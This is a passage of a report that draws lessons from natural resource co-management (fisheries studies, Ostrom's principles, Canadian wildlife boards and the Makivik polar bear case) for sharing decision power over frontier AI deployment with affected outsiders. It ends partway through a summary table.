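# Lessons from natural resource co-management for shared governance of AI developers

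## What is co-management, and why compare AI oversight with it?

In co-management, a government and the people who use or live near a natural resource share authority and responsibility for managing it. For example, fishers and officials agree on closed seasons, villagers and foresters decide who may cut wood, and Indigenous hunters and wildlife agencies work out how many caribou people may take. Such arrangements exist on every inhabited continent, and researchers have studied them for about forty years.

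Artificial intelligence raises a related problem. A few companies decide when a powerful AI model is ready for use, and people who had no part in the decision live with the results. Some writers, including one who proposed AI co-governance in the *Harvard Law Review*, think those people could share such decisions with the developers in a way that binds the developers. Co-management has a long record of attempts to share decisions between very unequal parties. Much of that record is discouraging, which is one reason to study it before designing anything similar for AI.

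### The decisions at issue

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model, and may be able to remove its safeguards. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can withdraw the model later, but this is no longer possible once it publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

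Deployment means making a model available to the public or to the company's own staff and software. It is high-stakes when the model's failure or misuse could cause severe or irreversible harm.

The main argument for giving outsiders a say is that they can bear that harm. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. The developer earns money from releasing it and knows more than anyone else about how it behaves. A hospital that has never been the developer's customer may lose its patient records to an attacker who used the model. The hospital and its patients are affected parties, meaning that they bear the consequences of a decision but don't control the organisation that makes it. They can sue afterwards or press for stricter laws, but neither gives them a part in the decision before the release. Some developers let outsiders test their models or advise on policy, but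 testing a model is different from sharing in the decision about it.

### What counts as co-management

Discussions of co-management usually start from a definition that Fikret Berkes and two colleagues published in 1991: "the sharing of power and responsibility between the government and local resource users". Carlsson and Berkes (2005), in *Co-management*, compare it with several other definitions, which differ mainly in how many parties they include and how equal those parties must be.

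The definition excludes ordinary state regulation, consultation, community self-government and industry self-regulation. Under ordinary state regulation, an agency writes and enforces the rules. Consultation adds a hearing or a comment period, but the agency keeps control of the rules. In *Defining Co-management*, a thesis that compares the field's competing definitions, Seid-Green (2014) counts an arrangement as co-management only if resource users have a real role in decisions and the government gives up some power. In community self-government, the users run the resource and the government plays little or no part. Industry self-regulation also relies on private decisions, made by firms. *Case studies on fisheries self-governance*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), contrasts such private institutions with co-management, which more often creates new governing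 bodies, especially in communities.

Large-scale cooperation can also fail to meet the definition. Under the North American Waterfowl Management Plan, governments, Indigenous organisations and conservation groups from Canada, the United States and Mexico protect wetlands together. But as *Co-management at a crossroads in Canada* points out, each party keeps its full decision-making authority, and the decisions bind only the partners.

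Scholars disagree about how strictly to define co-management. Svein Jentoft, a Norwegian social scientist who helped to found the field, complained in *The devil in the detail* (2004) that colleagues had stretched the term too far. If it only means that a government communicates with fishing communities, then any government could claim to practise it. He would reserve the term for cases in which users have a legal right to take part in making the rules, and he accepted that few states would then qualify. *Co-management of natural resources*, a handbook chapter from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), takes the opposite view. It argues that an advisory body shares power in practice if the authorities always adopt its recommendations, whereas people with formal seats may lose every vote.

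The handbook is right that formal seats can mislead, but Jentoft's strict definition seems the better guide for AI. The question here is whether outsiders can bind a developer that disagrees with them, and a loose definition would treat any developer that surveys its users as co-managed.

Co-governance is the wider idea that affected people, in any field, share in setting rules and aims as well as in day-to-day management. Pinkerton, in *Partnerships in management*, draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom to rank decisions by level. At the bottom are decisions about operations, such as when to fish. Above them are decisions about who makes the operating rules and who may fish, and at the top are decisions about how all those rules get made. A committee that only picks the closed season is co-managing, but it moves into co-governance if it also helps decide what the fishery is for and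 who sits on the committee. In AI, the equivalent difference would be between helping to run safety tests and helping to decide which results should block a release. The border is not sharp, and Carlsson and Berkes treat co-management as a form of governance.

### Where it came from

People practiced co-management before there was a theory of it, as Jentoft says, and some co-management institutions are centuries old. Lawsuits did much to shape the modern North American form. In Washington State, treaty tribes came to manage salmon jointly with the state after the 1974 Boldt decision, a federal court ruling on their fishing rights.

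In northern Quebec, the dispute was over a hydroelectric project that would dam numerous rivers on Cree land. According to the Cree Nation Government (2025), Canada did not recognise the rights of Aboriginal peoples at the time. The Cree and Inuit won an injunction against the construction in 1973. Negotiations followed, and the parties signed the final agreement in November 1975, according to the Land Claims Agreements Coalition's *The James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement*. *Experiences of the Nunavik Inuit with wildlife management*, a background paper on the agreement's first twenty years, calls the agreement essentially an out-of-court settlement.

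The agreement created Canada's first fish and wildlife co-management regime based on a land claim. Most later Canadian systems copied or borrowed from it, according to *Co-Management Agreements*, an appendix from Canada's Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples. Two of its features are relevant to AI. First, the developer of the disputed project was a party to the agreement. The signatories included Hydro-Québec, the state-owned power company, and two of its subsidiaries, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement*. Second, the Cree and Inuit gained their role by going to court and winning an order to stop the work, rather than by being invited.

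Fisheries scholars built a theory around such cases in the late 1980s. In 1989, Jentoft described co-management as a meeting point where the government's concern for efficient use and protection meets local concerns for equal opportunity and self-determination. The same year, Evelyn Pinkerton, a Canadian researcher, listed seven functions that fishers might share, from data gathering and enforcement to broad policy-making. The practical argument was that fishers who help write a rule are more likely to obey it, and that a government without their consent has to pay for heavy enforcement.

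These early writers considered only fishers and governments. By 2003 Jentoft had conceded that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say, "then more than just fishermen must be involved" (quoted in Seid-Green). This matters for AI because many of the people at risk do not use the product.

In the 1990s, aid donors brought the idea to Africa and often made their funding conditional on user participation. Hara and Nielsen (2002) reviewed the results across the continent in *A decade of fisheries co-management in Africa* and found that governments had mostly kept making the decisions and left communities to carry them out. They quote another researcher's summary of the fishers' position: "They, themselves, are managed, together with their resources."

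### Five levels of decision power

A board is the standing body through which the parties share decisions. Boards with similar names hold very different powers, so it helps to ask, for each decision, what the affected people could do if they disagreed. They may be informed or consulted. They may make the decision themselves, unless a higher authority overrides them and gives reasons. The decision may need both their consent and the other side's. Or they may have the final say.

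This scale adapts two older ones. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, drew on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, where she had been a federal adviser. Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation, because officials use the meetings to win support or to "cure" the participants. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism, because people can speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, count as citizen power. Arnstein admitted that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. She also thought the ladder would fit other institutions, and that big business would probably be the next to face demands for power.

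Sen and Nielsen (1996), in *Fisheries co-management*, reviewed 22 fisheries and sorted them by the roles that governments and users play in decisions. Their labels can be misleading, since in the "advisory" type the users make the decision and the government endorses it, which is nearly the reverse of the everyday meaning.

| Level | What affected people can do | Nearest rung in Arnstein | Nearest type in Sen and Nielsen |
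|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn of the decision | Informing | Instructive |
| Consulted | Give views that the authority may ignore | Consultation, placation | Consultative |
| Decides unless overridden with reasons | Make a decision that the authority must justify rejecting | None; between placation and partnership | Advisory |
| Must consent jointly | Block a decision | Partnership | Cooperative |
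| Decides finally | Settle the matter | Delegated power, citizen control | Informative |

Sen and Nielsen rank "advisory" above "cooperative" because users take the lead in advisory arrangements. This report reverses that order because a minister who can override the users makes the final decision, whereas joint consent gives each side a veto.

A meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, shows how little influence people can have when they are only informed. Elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds. Black representatives objected that the city had planned four for the white district and two for theirs. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs. Most of the residents did not follow it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer split.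 Although the residents formally agreed, Arnstein rightly classifies the case as informing.

Two statutory committees, one scientific and one drawn from the community, have a consultative role in Australia's Wet Tropics World Heritage Area. They advise the authority that manages the forest but have no power to decide, according to IIED's *Co-management organisations*, from the same handbook.

In the Canadian Arctic, the Nunavut Wildlife Management Board makes decisions that stand unless a minister overrides them. A minister who rejects one of its decisions on harvest limits has to give reasons, and the board then reconsiders before the minister makes the final choice. The treaty tribes of Washington State have more authority. Pinkerton describes them as co-equal with the state's fisheries department on everything from daily operations to making the rules.

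Communities more rarely have the final decision, and arrangements that give it to them come close to self-government. In Seed, a village of about 100 households in Rajasthan, a state law gives the assembly of all adults full control over land use within the village boundary. The village's executive committee cannot act without a resolution of the assembly.

One board can have two levels of authority at once. The committee for Waza National Park in Cameroon manages the land around the park but only advises on the park itself. Residents and herders hold 15 of its 23 voting seats, but their majority does not make the committee's advice on the park binding.

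### Common-pool resources and Ostrom's principles

Most co-management deals with common-pool resources, such as fish stocks, groundwater, forests and pastures. It is hard to keep people from using them, and what one person takes is no longer there for others. Each user therefore has a reason to take more before someone else does. For a long time, many economists saw state control and private ownership as the only remedies.

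Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that some communities had managed without either. She compared long-lived cases, among them Swiss alpine pastures and Spanish irrigation systems, with others that had failed, and drew out eight design principles that the durable ones tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people put in is in proportion to what they get out.
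3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the offence.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects the users' right to organise and make rules.
8. In large systems, local bodies nest inside regional and wider ones.

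Ostrom was describing groups that largely governed themselves, so her list is not a guide to sharing power with a ministry, let alone a company. An AI model on a developer's servers is also not a common-pool resource, because the developer can cut off any user and one person's use does not use up the model. The experience of dividing authority and checking how people use it might still carry over.

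### Four tests

The most basic test of any shared arrangement is who has the power to decide, and the five levels measure this. An example is what happens when a developer wants to release a model and the board objects.

A board with strong formal powers can still be captured, meaning steered to serve a narrow group such as the industry it oversees, a local elite or a government agency. Hara and Nielsen found that in South Africa's fishery for open-water fish and Mozambique's shrimp fishery, small communities faced well-organised associations of large companies and often lost. The second test is therefore whose interests the board serves once it is running.

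Information asymmetry means that one party holds facts or expertise that the others need to judge a decision. African fisheries departments supplied the science behind mesh sizes and closed seasons but seldom explained it clearly to the fishers. A frontier developer has a larger advantage, since it owns the model, the test results and the computers used to run and test it. So a board has to be able to obtain and understand the facts without relying on the company's account.

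The last test is durability. Most of the African governments had shared tasks voluntarily while keeping the legal authority, so they were free to take the tasks back. An entrenched arrangement is hard for one party to end because a treaty, constitution, statute or long-term contract protects it. The James Bay agreement has about the strongest entrenchment available, because Canada's Supreme Court has recognised it as a treaty under the constitution. But the committee that oversees hunting and fishing under the agreement is mainly advisory, so entrenchment can preserve a weak board too.

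## Does co-management produce better results?

The four tests concern how a board works. They don't show whether fish stocks, or the people who depend on them, do better when a government shares its authority. Much of the comparative research on this question is about fisheries. It suggests that co-management usually gives fishers more say and improves compliance, but that its effect on fish stocks is less certain. The research can't show how much of any improvement comes from sharing power, because co-management tends to come with money, staff and new fishing rights.

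### Five comparative studies

In *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011) scored 130 co-managed fisheries on eight outcomes and wrote that co-management "holds great promise for successful and sustainable fisheries worldwide". According to the University of Washington, where Hilborn is a professor, 40 percent of the fisheries scored positively on at least six outcomes and another 25 percent on four or five. About a third scored positively on three or fewer. Because every fishery in the sample was co-managed, the scores can't establish whether these fisheries did better than they would have under ordinary state regulation.

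*Assessing the impact of fisheries co-management interventions in developing countries* (Evans, Cherrett and Pemsl, 2011) screened 204 potential cases for studies that measured change and kept 29, which covered 90 sites and used 52 indicators. Fishers seemed to benefit overall, but most of the data came from the Philippines, and few general conclusions held without those data. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which maps the evidence on development programmes, rates its confidence in the review as "low".

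The most direct evidence on fish comes from *Comanagement of coral reef social-ecological systems* (Cinner, McClanahan and colleagues, 2012), a field study of 42 co-managed reef fisheries in Kenya, Tanzania, Madagascar, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. The researchers interviewed 960 fishers and other resource users, as well as local leaders, and counted fish underwater.

Two reviews from 2018 reached conclusions that seem to conflict. d'Armengol, Prieto Castillo and colleagues, in *A systematic review of co-managed small-scale fisheries*, gathered 91 cases from 37 countries and reported ecological and social gains. Whitehouse and Fowler (2018), in a meta-analysis in *Marine Ecology Progress Series*, gathered 43 samples from 32 studies. They also found social gains, but reported that the condition of the resource and fishers' access to it had worsened.

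| Study | Sample | Main comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | 130 co-managed fisheries | Between co-managed fisheries | 40% did well on at least six of eight outcomes |
| Evans and colleagues | 90 sites in developing countries | Change over time | Benefits overall, but few general findings without the Philippines |
| Cinner and colleagues | 42 reef fisheries in five countries | Reefs with no local management, and reefs closed to fishing | About twice as much fish as on reefs with no local management |
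| d’Armengol and colleagues | 91 small-scale fisheries in 37 countries | Mostly before and after | Ecological gains in 29 of the 40 cases that reported on ecology |
| Whitehouse and Fowler | 43 samples, 17 of them with enough data to pool | Before and after, or with and without | More participation, influence, control and compliance; resource in worse condition |

### More say and better compliance

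In both 2018 reviews, participation and compliance were generally higher under co-management. Whitehouse and Fowler divided each indicator's average score under co-management by its average score before co-management, or at a comparison site without it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios were 1.35 for participation, 1.37 for influence over decisions, 1.48 for control over the resource and 1.43 for compliance, and all four results were statistically significant. Among the cases that d'Armengol and colleagues collected, participation rose in 67 of the 71 that reported on it, and compliance in 34 of 48.

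Increased participation is weak evidence of better results, though, because a government can increase it just by inviting fishers to meetings, whatever the meetings decide. Compliance is more informative, and the findings fit the early argument that fishers are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. But the compliance scores are mostly based on what fishers told interviewers about their own community. In the reef study, 88 percent of the users said that people mostly or fully followed the rules, and some of them presumably had reasons to say so even if it wasn't true.

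Conflict and fairness improved less often. d'Armengol and colleagues found 42 cases that reported on conflict. It fell in 14, rose in 8 and stayed the same in 20. Only 14 cases reported on imbalances of power between the parties. Co-management reduced these imbalances in four cases, reinforced them in three and did not address them in seven. More conflict isn't always a bad sign, because a new forum can bring out grievances that people had no way to raise before. At Australia's Great Barrier Reef, managers accommodated Indigenous cultural aims, including the traditional hunting of endangered species, and disputes with tour operators and other residents increased. In Vietnam's Tam Giang Lagoon, by contrast, new fishery associations mediated long-running disputes over who could fish where.

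The evidence on income is mixed as well. Income rose in 14 of the 17 cases where d'Armengol and colleagues had information on it, whereas Whitehouse and Fowler had 11 cases with reported gains and 11 with reported losses. On the reefs, 54 percent of users thought co-management had helped their livelihoods. Wealthier users were more likely to say so, which may be a sign of elite capture, but Cinner and colleagues found no evidence that poorer users had lost out.

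### Whether there are more fish

Cinner and colleagues estimated that co-managed reefs held about 350 kilograms of fish per hectare (uncertainty range 265 to 450), compared with 177 (116 to 261) on reefs with no local management and 619 on reefs closed to fishing. The ranges for co-managed and unmanaged reefs come close but do not overlap. These estimates are better evidence than an opinion survey can give, but they cover only one period, and communities whose reefs were already healthier may have been more willing to manage them.

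The 2018 reviews relied on other researchers' studies. In the review by d'Armengol and colleagues, fish became more abundant in 20 of the 29 cases that reported on abundance and less abundant in five. Whitehouse and Fowler calculated that scores for the condition of the resource were about a fifth lower under co-management (a ratio of 0.79, with a range of 0.69 to 0.91).

The detailed numbers resolve part of this conflict. The finding about access is weak because 11 cases reported a loss of access and nine a gain, and the pooled estimate showed no consistent change. In the wider sample, the condition of the resource also got worse in 11 cases and better in nine. Among the individual results that were statistically significant, improvements outnumber declines by four to two. The argument that co-management harms fish therefore depends on the pooled estimate, which used at most 17 samples,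 10 of them from the Philippines.

The reviews also covered different fisheries, because they had different rules for including a study. d’Armengol and colleagues included only English-language articles and book chapters that described a change in at least one outcome, a rule that would exclude a study in which nothing changed. Chile and Fiji supplied the most cases, and the Philippines only five. Whitehouse and Fowler also searched for government reports, dissertations and unpublished data. They required a comparison over time or with another site, and rejected more than 90% of the papers they found. Of their 43 samples, 25 came from Bangladesh or the Philippines.

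The two reviews also combined results differently. d'Armengol and colleagues counted the cases in which an outcome rose or fell, regardless of the size of the study or the change. Whitehouse and Fowler pooled ratios, which account for the size of the change, and gave more weight to more precise studies. Their method is better in principle, but few studies had reported enough data for it.

Both reviews draw on fishers' own reports, and neither consists mainly of fish counts. Whitehouse and Fowler use "resource well-being" to mean the number and condition of fish as fishers perceive them, typically on a scale from 1 to 10. Of the 66 cases in which d'Armengol and colleagues could identify a research design, 54 compared the fishery with an earlier baseline, which researchers commonly reconstructed by asking users. Only 23 used a control group. Fishers know a great deal about their waters, but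 memory and disappointment can affect their answers. Someone who has just lost a favourite fishing spot to a closure may rate the whole fishery lower, while someone whose village receives project money may rate it higher.

These before-and-after comparisons are still harder to interpret because governments often turn to co-management as a last resort, when a fishery is already in trouble. In d'Armengol and colleagues, 42 of the 50 cases with information on earlier overfishing had been overfished before co-management began. A shrinking stock may keep shrinking after the reform, but more slowly than it otherwise would have, and this would look like a failure in a before-and-after study. Conversely, a stock at an unusually low point may recover by itself and make the reform look effective. Only comparison with a similar fishery without the reform can help separate the reform's effect from changes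 that would have happened anyway.

Whitehouse and Fowler suggest that the fish may have needed more time, because no arrangement in their sample had lasted more than about ten years. This is biologically plausible, but their data don't support it: they found no correlation between an arrangement's age and its results.

Publication bias probably makes the social results look better than they are. Researchers are more likely to publish a clear effect than a null result, and small studies with null results are the most likely to go unpublished. To check for this, Whitehouse and Fowler plotted each study's effect against its sample size. If no studies are missing, the small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. The plots were lopsided, and the studies that found either no gain or a loss in participation and similar indicators had the largest samples. Whitehouse and Fowler acknowledge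 that such plots can mislead, and report that organisations holding unpublished data were often unwilling to release them.

Together, the studies give fair support to the claim that co-management can protect fish, and the strongest evidence comes from the underwater counts. The decline in Whitehouse and Fowler seems to reflect crisis timing and fishers' perceptions more than harm from co-management, but harm is possible. Catches rose in 12 of their cases and fell in six, and if people catch more while the stock declines, they may be overfishing. Cinner and colleagues point out that people can organise to exploit a resource as well as to look after it.

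### Co-management on paper

All of these studies assume that the arrangements they label as co-management involve shared decisions, which may not be true in many places. The FAO, Duke University and WorldFish, a research organisation, examined fisheries policies in 58 countries and territories with the help of local experts. They matched each policy to the amount of fish caught under it to estimate how much of the catch came under formal co-management. Their data covered about 55 percent of the world's small-scale catch.

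According to FAO, Duke University and WorldFish's *Illuminating Hidden Harvests* (2023), national policies provide for co-management in fisheries that supply 40 percent of this catch. Fisheries where the experts thought fishers took a large part supply only half of that, or about 20 percent of the catch. Formal local provisions cover 90 percent of the catch, but participation is high for only 40 percent.

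The 20 percent figure has become the headline estimate of real co-management. *Small-scale fisheries and sustainable development*, an earlier summary of the project by FAO, Duke University and WorldFish, describes co-management as "likely implemented" for that share of the catch. The researchers inferred this from the experts' opinions of how much fishers were involved, treating high involvement as a sign that the policy was working in practice. Nobody checked how often a fishers' committee had changed a decision, so a fishery with frequent, lively consultation might count even if officials made every decision. Some of the experts also worked for fisheries ministries and may have been inclined to judge their own policies favorably. The true share could well be lower than 20 percent.

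The gap sometimes has causes other than officials refusing to give up control. A Kenyan fisheries researcher quoted by FAO, Duke University and WorldFish said that fishers there have legal rights to take part but often lack the capacity to build an organisation that could use them. High participation was most common in the Americas, Europe and Oceania, and least common in Africa and Asia.

In a later analysis of data from the same project, *Illuminating the multidimensional contributions of small-scale fisheries*, Basurto, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) instead examined the legal rights that written policies gave fishers in 51 countries. For 63.8 percent of the small-scale catch, no policy gave fishers an explicit right to take part in management. For 12.9 percent, fishers could help decide when, where and how to fish, but not who could fish. For another 20.9 percent, they had these management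 rights and either the right to exclude others or the right to transfer access. Fishers held all three rights for only 1.7 percent of the catch.

Counting countries would make fishers' management rights look much more widespread than they are. Nearly three-quarters of the countries in the 2023 study grant some fishers these rights, but they often apply to only a small area or a few fisheries. A lack of formal rights doesn't prove a lack of local control, however, because customary rules may operate where the law does not mention them, as Basurto and colleagues note.

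If a review of co-management includes many arrangements that exist mainly on paper, a weak average result is hard to interpret. It may mean that sharing power has little effect, or that many of the arrangements did not share much power in practice.

### What goes with success

Researchers have identified many conditions that accompany good results. Gutiérrez and colleagues found that the most important were community leaders, strong social cohesion, catch quotas for individuals or communities, and community-based protected areas. Whitehouse and Fowler noticed that the more successful schemes tended to have funding, their own staff, outside organisations to coordinate them and several years to get established. Schemes that lacked government recognition or enough money had trouble enforcing their rules.

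Cinner and colleagues also tested Ostrom's design principles by relating 22 characteristics of users, communities and institutions to the results on each reef. Several of her principles were associated with better livelihoods or compliance, and penalties that grow with the offence were clearly linked to higher compliance. The principles had little connection with the amount of fish, which depended more on how close the reef was to a market and how heavily people relied on fishing. Good institutions thus helped people cooperate but did not remove the commercial pressure on the reef. A board that oversees an AI developer would face commercial pressure too, and nothing in this study suggests that good procedures alone would offset it.

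Secure rights are often listed as a condition for successful co-management, because fishers who can keep outsiders away have more reason to leave fish for next year. On the reefs, though, compliance was lowest where communities had exclusive fishing grounds. Interviews suggested two reasons. Marriages between members and non-members made it hard to say who belonged. Many communities also had no patrol boats, so they couldn't enforce their right to exclude outsiders. By the time they had paddled or sailed out to stop an intruder, the intruder's motorboat was gone.

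It is much harder to tell which of these conditions caused the success. The two most successful schemes in Whitehouse and Fowler were in the Philippines. In each, a private firm ran the project, restored coastal habitat and had enough money to employ local people, who raised awareness and drew in the fishers' associations. The government provided little beyond legal advice and a legal framework. The restored habitat could have produced more fish even if the fishers had had no say.

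New access rights raise the same difficulty. In the study by d'Armengol and colleagues, 31 of the 60 fisheries with a known history had been open to anyone before co-management began. Afterwards, most of the fisheries with information on access had territorial rights, fishing permits or both. Limiting access to a fishery can protect fish whether a committee or a minister sets the limits.

Isolating the effect of shared power would require comparing fisheries that differ in how much power users have but are otherwise alike, and most of the information needed is missing. Only 48 of the 91 cases reviewed by d'Armengol and colleagues reported how the parties divided decisions. In 17 of them, government and users had equal power, at least in theory, and in 16 the users decided and the government endorsed the result. When d'Armengol and colleagues tested several factors at once, they found nothing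 significant, because so many studies left out so much information. They did find that arrangements that included a wide range of interests were about nine times as likely to report improved results as unchanged ones, but the margin of error is roughly as large as the estimate.

Whitehouse and Fowler come closest to saying that a community's power itself affects results. They write that in the more successful schemes, either communities led and the government gave their rules legal force, or the two shared management equally. But they had too few cases for a formal test, and in some of these the conditions overlapped too much to separate their effects. An experiment could isolate the effect of power by giving similar communities the same money and staff but different amounts of authority. Researchers have run randomised trials of community monitoring, but monitoring is only one part of co-management.

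The choice of comparison also matters. Where co-management replaced management by the national government, conflict fell in 10 of the 15 cases that d'Armengol and colleagues could classify. Where it replaced customary local management, conflict fell in only one of six. There are too few cases for the difference to be statistically significant, but the benefit of sharing power may depend on what was there before. On the reefs, the alternative was no local management, so the extra fish show that some management is better than none. For AI, the more useful comparison would be between a shared board and a competent public regulator with the same budget, staff and access to the developer. None of the five studies makes such a comparison.

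## How much power do co-management boards have?

Comparative studies of fisheries rarely record who prevails when the parties disagree. This is easier to study in Canada's northern wildlife boards, because the treaties that created them set out each step of a decision. One dispute over polar bears also went to court, where the government had to hand over its internal documents.

### Five polar bears

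The Nunavik Inuit of northern Quebec hunt in the surrounding waters. Their treaty with Canada, which came into force in 2008, set up the Nunavik Marine Region Wildlife Board to manage wildlife offshore. The Federal Court of Appeal (2021) described the board's powers at length in *Makivik v. Canada*.

The board has seven members. Makivik (now spelled Makivvik), which represents the Nunavik Inuit, appoints three. Federal ministers appoint two, and a minister from the neighbouring territory of Nunavut appoints one. These six nominate candidates for chair, and a federal minister and a Nunavut minister jointly choose one. Apart from the chair, the board is split evenly between Inuit and government appointees, so the chair can cast the deciding vote.

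The treaty gives the board "sole authority" to set, change or remove the number of animals of each species that people may take in a year. The board has the same authority over other hunting rules, such as a required ratio of males to females. But the treaty also leaves the government with "ultimate responsibility" for wildlife. For federal matters, the two sides reach a decision in five steps:

1. The board sends the minister an initial decision, which stays confidential.
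2. The minister accepts it, or rejects it and gives written reasons. The minister can't amend it at this stage.
3. After a rejection, the board reconsiders in light of the reasons and makes a final decision, which it may publish.
4. The minister accepts, rejects or changes the final decision, and again has to give reasons for a rejection or change.
5. If the minister accepts or changes it, the government must put the result into effect without delay.

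"Sole authority" lets the board decide first, and again after an objection, but the minister makes the final decision. The authority isn't strictly exclusive either. In autumn 2024 the fisheries department used a discretionary power under the treaty to make interim changes to some rules for hunting bowhead whales, according to a letter from the Nunavik Marine Region Wildlife Board (2025).

The polar bear dispute began in January 2012, when the federal environment minister asked the board to set limits after a large rise in hunting. The board started with the southern Hudson Bay population, which the Cree and the Inuit of Nunavut also hunt. It waited for an aerial survey, held a three-day public hearing in February 2014 and then commissioned a study of Inuit knowledge, based on interviews with elders, hunters and local officials in three communities. A seven-page table summarised the answers,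 but the full report did not appear until 2018.

The board settled on 28 bears a year. This was at the low end of its estimates of past harvests, and the board believed the population had stayed fairly stable under those harvests. Some scientific data suggested that the bears' physical condition was getting worse, but Inuit had not noticed this. The board also adopted nine other rules but declined to require hunters to take two males for every female.

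A deputy minister, acting for the minister during an election, rejected the decision. He wrote that a limit of 28 was probably unsustainable and that hunters should not remove more than 4.5 percent of the population each year. He also asked for the two-to-one rule. He did not mention the study of Inuit knowledge or the nine other rules. The board reconsidered and kept the limit at 28. It also kept the nine rules because neither government had objected to them. In October 2016 the minister cut the limit to 23, imposed the two-to-one rule, and rejected or changed four of the other nine rules. No federal environment minister had changed one of the board's decisions before.

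Makivik learned what officials had told the minister about the Inuit study only after it went to court and the government disclosed her file. The officials had complained that the available documents did not state how many people the researchers had interviewed or how large an area the observations covered. They therefore found it hard to weigh the study against the scientific results, and they treated the conflict between the two as a reason for caution. These were fair questions to raise about a seven-page table, but nobody had put them to the board, which might have been able to answer them.

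### What the court decided

A lower court dismissed the case in 2019, but in 2021 the Court of Appeal partly allowed Makivik's appeal. The judgment leaves ministers a lot of freedom in what they decide but much less in how they explain their decisions.

Makivik and its allies lost on almost every substantive point. The board had argued that a minister may override its decisions only if they are unreasonable, but the court found no such general limit in the treaty. The one narrow exception is for decisions about the Inuit's basic needs, which a minister may reject only if the evidence does not support them. Both the board and the minister may restrict Inuit hunting only as far as conservation requires, but the judges accepted that the two could disagree about what it requires.

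The judges also did not accept that the minister had ignored Inuit knowledge. Her limit implied a harvest rate of about 4.7 percent, slightly above the usual scientific ceiling, and there was evidence that she would have set a lower limit without the Inuit information. They held that she could be cautious when the evidence conflicted and could consider the risk of new restrictions on international trade in polar bears.

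Makivik won on the duty to give reasons. The treaty requires a minister to explain a rejection so that the board can reconsider, and the court held that the board can't do so properly without the real reasons. It agreed with Makivik that the board must be able to respond to "all the issues and factors that the Minister plans to rely on". Officials had kept their doubts about the study from the board throughout, and raised their objections to the other rules only after its final decision. The government had therefore breached the honour of the Crown, a constitutional principle that requires it to deal honourably with Indigenous peoples.

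The judges did not go as far as requiring the two sides to keep talking throughout the process. The parties had negotiated a fixed exchange of decisions and reasons, and a duty to raise every concern as it arose would have added to the treaty. A minister can apparently fulfill her duty by putting all her concerns in the rejection letter, even if she never meets the board.

The limit of 23 bears stayed in place. Makivik at first asked the courts to quash the minister's decision and send it back to her, but later asked only for a declaration, a formal statement that the government had acted wrongly. The lower court refused even that, citing the Supreme Court of Canada's 2017 instruction that judges leave treaty partners room to settle their own disagreements. The Court of Appeal granted the declaration, partly because the parties still had to set limits for two other polar bear populations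 and could have repeated the same mistakes.

Makivvik (2021) called the judgment an important victory, but said it was still concerned about how governments used Inuit knowledge. The judgment's practical gains are harder to identify. In 2024 and 2025 the board and its Cree counterpart held two rounds of hearings on rules for polar bear hunting. The Nunavik Marine Region Wildlife Board (2024) lists presentations by federal officials on science and management, as well as studies of Inuit and Cree knowledge. It also set deadlines for written questions to the parties and for their answers. Such an exchange in 2014 might have revealed the officials' doubts, though the boards may have planned this one regardless of the judgment.

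The judgment came almost ten years after the minister's request and nearly five years after she cut the limit. A late ruling still has some value in wildlife management, because the parties will have to set limits again. It would help a board much less if the board had objected to the publication of an AI model's weights.

### Other arrangements on the scale

On the five-level scale, the Nunavik board is at the level where a board's decisions stand unless a minister overrides them and gives reasons. The Nunavut Wildlife Management Board, created by a 1993 treaty for the much larger territory to the north, is at the same level. The political scientist Graham White notes in *Not the Almighty* (2008) that this treaty recognises the need for an effective Inuit role in wildlife management but leaves ultimate responsibility with the government.

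The Nunavut board's decisions can have large effects. In 2026 it raised the annual limit for Baffin Island caribou from 550 to 6,000, and the territorial government announced in *Effective Immediately* (2026) that it had accepted the increase. But the board depends on a minister to give its decisions legal force. In September 2025, for example, a minister who had accepted a board decision on polar bear limits amended the territory's limits to match it, according to the Government of Nunavut's *Polar Bear Total Allowable Harvest Order, amendment* (2025).

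The Nunavut Water Board's authority depends on the size of the project. A federal minister can reject a licence for a large project, such as a diamond mine, but has to give written reasons and can't alter the conditions the board attached. For smaller projects, which account for most of its licences, the board's decision is final.

Canada and the Haida Nation both claim Gwaii Haanas, a protected group of islands off British Columbia. In 1993 they agreed to manage the area together despite that dispute, through an Archipelago Management Board with equal numbers from each side. The board decides by consensus. If its members can't agree, the question goes to the Haida Nation's council and the federal government, and the contested action waits while they try to settle it. Each side can therefore block the other's proposals. This protects the Haida against new activities they oppose, but it helps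 them less when they want Canada to change something.

The treaty tribes of Washington State instead get their power from treaty rights that federal courts have enforced. In treaties of the 1850s, the tribes kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" settlers. In the 1974 Boldt decision, a federal court interpreted this as a right to take up to half of the harvestable fish passing through those places. The state resisted, and the court took over much of the work of regulating the fishery. In 1979 the US Supreme Court upheld the main part of the ruling.

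Joint consent most closely describes how the tribes and the state now plan the salmon seasons, but the tribes' position depends more on their share of the catch than on seats or votes. The state can't outvote them and take their half. Either side can also bring a dispute back to the federal court, so state officials have good reason to reach an agreement rather than risk a court order.

| Body | Decision | Level | If the parties disagree |
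|---|---|---|---|
| Nunavik and Nunavut wildlife boards | Harvest limits | Decides unless overridden with reasons | The board reconsiders, then the minister makes the final choice |
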